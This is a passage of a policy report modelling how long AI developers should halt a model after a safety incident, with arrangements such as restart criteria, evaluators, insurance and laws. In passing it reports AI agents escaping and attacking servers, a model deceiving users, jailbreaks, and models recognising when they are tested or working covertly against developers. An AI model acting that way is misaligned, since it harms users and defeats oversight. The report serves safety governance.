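### When another day is worth its cost

The tests tell a developer how likely the fault is to return. How low that chance should be depends on what a recurrence would cost and what the delay costs. Let c be the daily cost of the halt, H the harm from a recurrence, and p(t) the probability of a recurrence after t days of review. The total expected cost is:

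c·t + p(t)·H

As the length of the review, t, increases, the total cost of delay rises and the expected harm falls. Another day of review is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected harm by more than c, the daily cost of delay. The sum of the two is lowest when one more day would reduce expected harm by exactly c.

To get an answer in days, the model needs an assumption about how fast the review reduces the risk. A simple one is that each day removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains:

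p(t) = p0·exp(−t/τ)

Here p0 is the probability at the start and τ is the time in which the review removes about 63% of the risk. The best review length is τ·ln(p0·H/(τ·c)), or zero if this value is negative.

Assume p0 is 5%, τ is ten days and H is $20 billion, and let c be the $29 million a day in lost sales from the earlier example. The best review length is then about 12 days.

| Length of review | Cost of the halt | Chance of recurrence | Expected harm | Total |
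|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | $0 | 5.0% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 5 days | $145 million | 3.0% | $607 million | $752 million |
| 12 days | $348 million | 1.5% | $301 million | $649 million |
| 20 days | $580 million | 0.7% | $135 million | $715 million |
| 30 days | $870 million | 0.2% | $50 million | $920 million |

Small errors in the length of the review matter little here, because any review of 7 to 18 days costs at most about 8% more than the minimum. Skipping the review costs 54% more than the minimum, and a 30-day review costs 42% more.

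The main halts of 2026 lasted about 11 to 18 days, but this isn't evidence that they were the right length, because different assumptions would have given a different answer.

Real reviews reduce risk less smoothly than this formula implies. Engineers may spend eight days looking for the cause while the risk stays at 5%, then make a repair on the ninth day that cuts it to 1%. A developer that ended the review as soon as a day's cost exceeded that day's reduction in expected harm would stop after the first day, even though the full nine days cost $261 million and remove $800 million of expected harm. Developers should therefore compare whole plans and not treat a slow start as evidence that the review is failing.

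### The developer's best length and society's

The 12-day result assumes that the developer pays for all the harm. If it pays for only 30%, because the people who bear the rest are never compensated, the best review length for the developer drops to about eight hours. If it pays for less than 29%, it does best with no review.

Society's daily loss from the halt may also differ from the developer's. Customers usually value a service at more than they pay for it, and the developer's accounts don't include the extra value they lose. If society loses $60 million a day, the best review length for society is about five days, which is shorter than 12 days but still about 15 times as long as the developer would choose.

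Customers who switch to a rival affect this calculation less than the developer's managers might think, because the rival gains the revenue the developer loses. Society loses only the cost of switching and any difference in quality between the two models. If most customers have a good alternative, society's loss could be far smaller than the developer's. If society loses $10 million a day, the best length for the review is 23 days.

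| Whose costs count | Daily cost of the halt | Harm counted | Best length | Chance of recurrence at return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that bears all the harm | $29 million | $20 billion | 12.4 days | 1.5% |
| Developer that bears 30% of it | $29 million | $6 billion | 0.3 days | 4.8% |
| Society, few good alternatives | $60 million | $20 billion | 5.1 days | 3.0% |
| Society, many good alternatives | $10 million | $20 billion | 23.0 days | 0.5% |

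A developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe would ruin it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build a very powerful AI, where a catastrophe caused by either would ruin both. Suppose deployment costs $1 billion and has a 95% chance of ending safely, and ruin would cost each company $10 billion. By the paper's formula, the leader expects to gain from deploying if the prize is worth more than about $1.6 billion. Counting the rival's ruin as well raises the threshold to about $2.1 billion, even before adding the harm to anyone else. If the prize is worth an amount between the two, a leader that fully accounts for the danger to itself still deploys too early.

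### When the review reduces the risk slowly, or not at all

The most doubtful number in the model is τ. Keeping the other inputs of the 12-day example, the best length changes like this:

| Time to remove 63% of the risk (τ) | Best length of review |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 5.7 days |
| 5 days | 9.7 days |
| 10 days | 12.4 days |
| 20 days | 10.9 days |
| 30 days | 4.2 days |
| 35 days or more | 0 |

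A review can end early if safety work goes quickly, because little risk remains. It can also end early if the work goes very slowly, because each extra day reduces harm by less than the delay costs. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model of when to launch an AI far more capable than humans, where both very fast and very slow safety progress favour launching early.

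In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's preprint about slowing AI development as a whole, Gan (2026) writes that nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces risk. According to Gan, a regulator can guarantee limits on both danger and delay only if it knows that safety research is at least moderately productive. In Gan's main scenario, developers must cut the danger of the final model 57-fold, which takes 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to safety.

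The same conflict can arise in a review of a few weeks. Suppose a developer promises to return a model within 14 days and to cut the chance of a recurrence from 5% to 0.5%. It can keep both promises only if τ is about six days or less. If τ is ten days, the same reduction takes 23 days, so the developer has to miss the date or accept more risk.

Gan's scenario rests on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also starts from a judgement that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which corresponds to a τ of about 19 months in the formula used here. That estimate concerns the danger of AI development in general, so it is little help in judging how long engineers need to close a gap in a network. But an incident can reveal either kind of problem. If a model deceives its users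 because of how developers train such models, a few weeks of repair may make little difference.

In that case, the formula gives a best length of zero. This means that reviewing is a poor use of time, but the model may still be too unsafe to return. The developer then has to decide whether to restore it at all. Six months of sales at $29 million a day are worth about $5.3 billion. If a recurrence would cause $20 billion of harm, a developer that bears all of it should withdraw the model for good when the chance of a recurrence over those six months is above 26%. A developer that bears 30% of the harm would keep selling until the chance reached 88%.

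### Unknown harm and convenient inputs

Developers rarely know how much harm a recurrence would cause. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it would cost $2 billion and a 1% chance that it would cost $1.8 trillion. The average is about $20 billion, so the best length for the review is again 12 days. Nine-tenths of that average comes from the extreme case, which almost certainly won't happen and which nobody has good data on. If the developer leaves it out as too speculative, the best length falls to zero.

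It is just as easy to set too long a review. In the example, a tenfold increase in either the harm or the starting probability adds 23 days, so someone who wants a long halt can justify one by imagining a worse disaster.

A manager who wants an early return can justify it with plausible figures. Cutting the starting probability from 5% to 3% and the harm from $20 billion to $12 billion reduces the best review length from 12 days to two. Both changes would look like reasonable disagreements, and an honest team under pressure could make them without noticing.

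The model is more useful for working out what a proposed restart date implies. If c is $29 million and τ is ten days, a three-day review is best only if the expected harm at the start is about $390 million. If a recurrence would cause $20 billion of harm, its probability before any review would have to be 2%. A board member or regulator can then ask what evidence supports the 2% figure, which is easier to discuss than whether three days is enough.

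### Harm that nobody can undo

The cost formula treats a recurrence as a monetary cost, but some harms are permanent, such as deaths or the publication of instructions for a weapon. A developer that has waited too long can resume deployment the next day, but it may not be able to undo the harm caused by resuming too early.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies this problem for the whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case its damage exceeds its benefits in each sector that uses it, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. Society doesn't know in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

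In the model, a sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it later. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how soon it would come, how likely the sector is to be unable to stop, and how much damage would follow. Sectors with little potential for damage should therefore adopt first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows.

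Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the disaster exists, an average wait of 20 years before it appears, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Their formula implies that about 3% of sectors would have adopted it after 20 years and 29% after 30. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage.

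These long periods depend heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future gains and losses at 4% a year, barely above the 3.8% growth rate, so permanent damage in the distant future weighs almost as much as damage today. They also ignore people's aversion to risk and any rules that might prevent misuse. They acknowledge great uncertainty about the right parameter values.

Their argument supports caution about permanent harm, but not a long halt after a particular incident. In their example, 18 days without a disaster lower the estimated chance of a future one from 20% to 19.96%, so society learns almost nothing by simply waiting a few weeks. A halt is worth its cost only if engineers use the time to find and repair something.

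They also find that companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage, which is the same reason the private and social review lengths above differ. As one remedy, they consider letting less dangerous sectors adopt it freely while barring the others until a set date. A staged return to deployment after an incident can work in a similar way.

Gans (2024) makes the main objection in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans argues that some harms appear only in real use, so holding the technology back also delays their discovery.

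In Gans's two-period model, a technology brings a benefit b in each period and may cause damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is easy to withdraw, society can use it in the first period, learn whether it is harmful, and stop before the second if it is. Trying the technology can then be worthwhile even if using it for the first period alone would not be.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Society should use the technology if the chance of damage is below 33% without learning, or below 49% with learning. The formula in Gans's manuscript gives 90% instead of 49% because it has a minus sign where the payoffs in the same proof require a plus. His argument still holds after the correction, but the case for early use is much weaker.

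Gans's argument applies to some returns after an incident. OpenAI, for example, had to resume large training runs to find out whether its new scoring worked at full scale. But the argument holds only if someone notices the harm soon after it occurs and the developer can stop it, and a developer can't take either for granted. When OpenAI restarted training in October, it was still discovering what its agents had done months earlier. If the harm is permanent, Gans's model implies that people who are optimistic about the technology should slow down.

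### When waiting endangers people

A halt can also cause deaths, for example if a hospital loses a tool that helps its doctors find cancers. The model can include these deaths in the daily cost. Suppose the halt leads to three extra deaths a day and society values preventing each at $10 million. This raises the daily cost from $29 million to $59 million and cuts the best length for the review from 12 days to about five. If the developer can keep the hospital's tool running safely while halting everything else, the calculation no longer includes these deaths and the best length is 12 days again.

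Bostrom makes the most ambitious argument against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live and that success would give them 1,400. On those assumptions, launching such an AI immediately would raise life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. If safety improves with time, he finds that a delay is often worthwhile, but usually one of no more than a few years.

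He counts only people already alive. Including future generations would make extinction count as far worse and favour a longer wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the deaths matter to a restart decision only if the halt delays the cures. Taking a chatbot off sale for two weeks while similar models remain available would barely delay them. A pause in training might, if rivals also paused and the lost time was never made up. Bostrom also expects a delay to be most valuable after developers have built the system and before they fully deploy it, when they can test it directly.

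A halt may also leave some of the danger in place. Gan distinguishes between the risk from models already in use and the risk of training stronger ones, and a pause in training removes only the second. If the models in use are also dangerous, they add to the harm each day of the pause unless the developer restricts them too. The pause is then worthwhile only if the safety work reduces future risk by more than the existing models add.

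## Arrangements that reduce the pressure to restart

A developer is likely to restart too early if each day of a halt is expensive, if other people would bear most of the harm from a recurrence, or if the person deciding has sales targets to meet. Each arrangement below changes one of these conditions. A developer can adopt some of the arrangements alone, but others need customers, rivals or governments to agree.

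### Return criteria written before an incident

Managers tend to accept weaker evidence of safety when a halt is costing them money. A developer can guard against this by writing restart criteria before any incident occurs. A useful criterion names a test, the result it requires and the person who runs it. For a jailbroken model, the criterion might be that two outside teams, both able to jailbreak the halted version, both fail to jailbreak the repaired one. "Confidence in the safeguards" doesn't work as a criterion, because managers can decide at any time that they have it.

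OpenAI restarted some tests too early in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the company's legal structure, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed within a week. A rule requiring someone to explain the agents' behaviour, as well as repair the server, before tests resumed might have prevented the attack.

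Written safety policies are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve, which typically call for tests during training and before and after release. But companies can change their own policies. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, but the clause still lets it relax its requirements when competition is strongest, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

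Policies also go out of date. OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025 and set no safeguards for models at the "critical" level, because it intended to add them before any model got there. Astra reached that level before OpenAI had added them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was already writing another version by then.

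California penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, which could make return criteria enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this by writing a second, weaker document for California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models but only "in some cases" internal ones, so it would miss most of the work that OpenAI halted in 2026. A law that enforces companies' promises therefore also needs to set a minimum for them.

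### A decision-maker without a revenue target

Since December 2023, OpenAI's board has had the right to overrule executives on releases, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation now holds the power to halt a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions.

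The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were, or why the committee intervened.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff for this work. In September, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two people who recently joined both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, so they could have their own reasons to want a halted model back. In its November account of its process, OpenAI says the committee "may" oversee decisions to move a model to the next stage, so outsiders can't be sure which restarts it has to approve.

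Vaccine trials separate the decision to restart from the company's financial interests more completely. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials during the Covid-19 pandemic after participants fell ill. An independent safety board investigates and recommends that the company restart, stay stopped or restart slowly with more testing. Regulators then accept the recommendation or ask for more information. This process can be slow. For example, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

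### Fallback models and cash

A good fallback model reduces the sales that a developer loses each day. In the earlier example, if the fallback preserves 90% of revenue instead of 60%, the loss falls from $29 million a day to $7 million. For a developer that bears all the harm from a recurrence, the best length for the review would then rise from 12 days to about 26.

The fallback keeps that much revenue only if customers have tested it before the halt. Some Fable 5 customers already get part of this testing by accident, because their software receives answers from Opus 4.8 when the classifier blocks a request. A developer could also run drills, sending willing customers' requests to the fallback for an hour each month. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree in advance with safety-critical customers on fallbacks, including ordinary software and human operators. They add that relying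 less on AI in the first place would be safer in some fields.

A fallback model doesn't help if it has the same fault as the model it replaces. It is unlikely to share a vulnerability to a jailbreak that exploits one model's classifier, but quite likely to share dishonest behaviour that comes from the way a company trains all its models.

Cash reserves let a developer wait without asking lenders or investors for help, though they don't reduce the loss. Suppose a small developer earns $2 million a day and spends $2.2 million, and a halt cuts its revenue by half. It would then lose $1.2 million a day, and a $72 million reserve would last 60 days. Anthropic has far more cash than it needs for a halt of that length. A smaller company will be tempted to spend its reserve on chips, especially if rivals are doing so, unless its board or lenders require it to keep the money.

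### Returning in stages

A staged return lets a developer earn some revenue and collect evidence from real use while limiting the harm. In the earlier example, the model fails about 500 times a day in 50 million requests. If the developer sends it only 1% of those requests, it fails about five times a day, and engineers have a good chance of seeing a failure on the first day. If they see none in those 500,000 requests, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 167,000, assuming they would notice a failure and the requests are typical.

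Most of the year's restarts were staged in some way, including those of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company acknowledges that the reviews slow its releases.

If a developer restores access to trusted customers first, it may learn little about how the model handles attacks, because those customers rarely attack it. Attackers could also break into the customers' accounts. In a hypothetical scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a developer decides against leaving a faulty model available to approved customers for this reason. Limiting users also does little about an agent that can escape, because a single escaped agent could harm people who never used the product. And if a developer announces dates for each stage in advance, it will feel pressure to keep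 to them regardless of the evidence.

### Contracts with customers, suppliers and lenders

A contract clause that allows safety halts, as O'Brien and colleagues advise, would remove a developer's fear of breaching the contract by halting. Customers will worry that a developer could call an ordinary failure a safety halt to avoid paying them, so the clause should require a written description of the incident and, for a long halt, confirmation from an outsider.

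Service credits also need careful design. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so an 18-day halt would break it many times over. Excluding safety halts from the credits would shift the loss to customers, who did nothing wrong. A fixed payment at the start would treat them better without rewarding a quick return. A developer that owes its customers $5 million for each day of a halt saves money by restarting sooner. If it instead owes $90 million on the first day, it pays the same for an 18-day halt as it would at the daily rate, but a longer review adds nothing to the bill. However, a large first payment discourages managers from halting at all.

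Computing contracts could let the developer move its capacity to other work, lend it back to the supplier or use it later. In the earlier example, finding a use for all the freed chips reduced the cost of an 18-day halt from $527 million to about $232 million. Suppliers will charge for this flexibility, and it is worth least when several developers halt together and nobody wants the spare chips. Loan agreements could also suspend their income tests during a safety halt, so that the developer doesn't have to finish its review by a lender's deadline. Little is public about the terms developers have negotiated on these points.

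### Whether insurers pay for a voluntary halt

Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually pays only when physical damage, such as a fire, stops a company from working, so it usually wouldn't cover income lost from halting an AI model. Cyber insurance is a closer fit because many policies cover income lost after a security breach or computer failure, once a waiting period of some hours has passed. Some also cover a voluntary shutdown, but typically only one meant to contain an attack, and often only with the insurer's consent.

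A developer might have an insurance claim if it switched off its servers because an intruder was inside them, but probably not if it withdrew a working model because the model deceived users, since nothing had failed in the usual sense. Losses from the June order against Fable 5 would also be hard to claim, because cover for government orders commonly depends on physical damage nearby. Any real claim would depend on the wording of the policy, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have cover written for a voluntary safety halt.

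Insurers could sell developers a policy that pays a fixed sum for each day deployment is suspended, once an independent body confirms the incident. This would reduce the daily cost of waiting. The insurer could also require written criteria for resuming deployment before selling the policy. But a developer that recovers most of its losses has less reason to prevent incidents. One flaw could also halt several developers at once, so the insurer might face all its largest claims in the same week.

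### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who already work inside a company can begin checking a repair on the first day of a halt because they know how its systems work. They also make a careless restart riskier for managers, since someone independent may publish what happened, although they don't reduce the cost of waiting.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without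 revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will study bad behaviour in the company's largest RL run, and Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for models that work covertly against their developers. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, and Goodfire will study what happens inside its models during training. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that this falls well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what matters most at a restart.

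Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they also worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report and know how such negotiations go.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and neither has given the evaluators the power to delay a restart. The small number of evaluators is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compares the six with the large teams of resident examiners at big banks. But six people could reasonably check a single repair after an incident if they dropped their other work.

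Evaluators can also keep their tests secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. After an incident, such secrecy would prevent a developer from tuning the repaired model to pass the tests used to decide whether to redeploy it.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case shifts the burden of proof, because someone must argue in writing that continuing is safe before work resumes. Under the guidelines OpenAI published in September, several senior people, including the research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

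Several vetoes help only if the people holding them judge independently. If each of three reviewers would wrongly approve an unsafe run 40% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would approve it about 6% of the time. If they read the same summary and share a worry about a competitor, the chance that all three approve it could be close to 40%. Research leaders also depend on the run's success for their results, so their performance reviews would have to give safety real weight.

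According to the Indian Express, the guidelines say developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold above which the run is blocked. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate training data or grade other models. Without such records, a company could withdraw a faulty model but still pass its fault on to the successor.

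*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", so a case for restarting training in a sealed environment doesn't justify selling the resulting model. Safety cases have failed in other industries. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI company in a hurry to restart could easily make the same mistakes.

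### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it proposed in June. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic would start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It would respond less strongly to minor jailbreaks, which should prevent some unnecessary halts.

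By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might have scored it differently on 12 June, before anyone had run the comparison with weaker models. Someone other than the developer needs to give the score, at least provisionally.

The scale also measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score, even if it does as much damage as before. If every developer follows the scale, the industry could gradually come to deploy more dangerous models without any one jailbreak seeming serious. The scale also doesn't apply to agents that escape by themselves, which caused most of OpenAI's halts.

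### Pausing together

If all the leading developers halted deployment together, none would lose customers to the others. But their customers would have no other leading developer to switch to, so a joint halt can cost society more per day than a halt at one company. A joint halt makes most sense when several models have the same dangerous flaw.

In the United States, an agreement between competing developers to delay restarting could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. A safety motive is not enough to excuse one. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition would lead to unsafe construction. There is also some reason to worry that rivals might agree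 to delay a useful technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

Each company can decide on its own to halt, which carries less antitrust risk than agreeing with competitors to do so. Companies can also ask the government to impose a pause on everyone, since antitrust law generally protects lobbying. If they want to halt together, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan, though an answer may take longer than the halt. A short joint halt to repair a shared flaw would be easier to defend than an open-ended pause. Discussing return dates would add to the legal risk, and companies can share the details of the flaw without discussing those dates.

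A common safety standard is another way to reduce the pressure to restart, provided that each company still makes its own release decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have separately proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They argue that cautious developers would then no longer be at a disadvantage.

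InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The proposal would measure ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal code. A rival that doubts the scores has little reason to hold back.

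### Laws that can stop a model or delay its return

Most of the new AI laws require developers to report incidents, but few let officials stop a model. The table shows the laws as of December 2026.

| Law | In force | Reporting incidents | Power over a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
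| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No specific power; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No specific power; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU has the strongest power of the three. The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding, which would let it turn a repair plan into enforceable conditions for a return. It had held these enforcement powers for only four months by December. (The EU's July amendments postponed a different set of duties, for high-risk uses of AI.)

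The American fines are too small to affect a restart. A developer with sales of $29 million a day loses $1 million in about 50 minutes offline. California's definition of a reportable incident also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in during a test may not count if it hurt nobody. MINT Research reports that from 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. An annual audit can show whether a company followed its return criteria, but only after the model is back.

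Congress has not passed a general law on returning AI models to service after a safety incident, although both OpenAI and Anthropic want federal rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a system modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with protections against political favouritism.

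The FAA's refusal to follow Boeing's schedule shows the value of a regulator that loses no sales during a halt. Such a regulator also needs a published standard, and the Fable 5 order shows the danger of not having one. Dean W. Ball, who had worked in the White House, wrote while the model was offline that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a release. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he predicted that officials would keep refusing until a standard existed, and he noted that the government's own AI testing centre had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball thought the security concerns were legitimate but objected that companies had no way to satisfy them.

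Fable 5 returned within days, so officials were more flexible than he expected. But when a company must negotiate its return privately, a political quarrel can delay it by weeks and a friendship can speed it up by as much. A published standard, written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal would limit the influence of these relationships. The law would also have to say what happens if officials miss their deadline, because a government could cut the agency's staff, which would end oversight if models return automatically and amount to a ban if they stay off.

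### Fixed waits and the fear of reporting

A compulsory minimum wait after every incident would leave managers with nothing to gain from rushing, but no single length suits every fault. With a 14-day minimum, a developer that fixed and tested a trivial flaw in one day would lose another $377 million in sales at the earlier rate. After an incident like Uber's, where even a limited return took nine months, 14 days would barely cover the first stage of the work, and a company could cite the completed wait as evidence of safety. A short minimum that gives outsiders time to examine the incident, followed by restart criteria with no fixed date, would limit both problems.

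Costly halts also discourage developers from reporting faults. Suppose a company finds a flaw that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering. If reporting it leads to an 18-day halt that costs $527 million, a company that cares only about money will stay silent unless discovery would cost it more than about $2.6 billion. A $1 million fine would barely change that calculation. Lawsuits, lost customers or employees who would tell the public might change it more.

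Aviation regulators encourage companies to report their own violations by giving lighter penalties to those that do. The FAA generally waives fines when an airline promptly discloses a violation and corrects it. For AI, a regulator could promise that developers that report a fault early may keep the safe parts of their service running during the review, while those that hide the same fault must withdraw the whole service. The promise would have to exclude faults too dangerous for any part of the service to keep running, which are the ones a company has most reason to hide.
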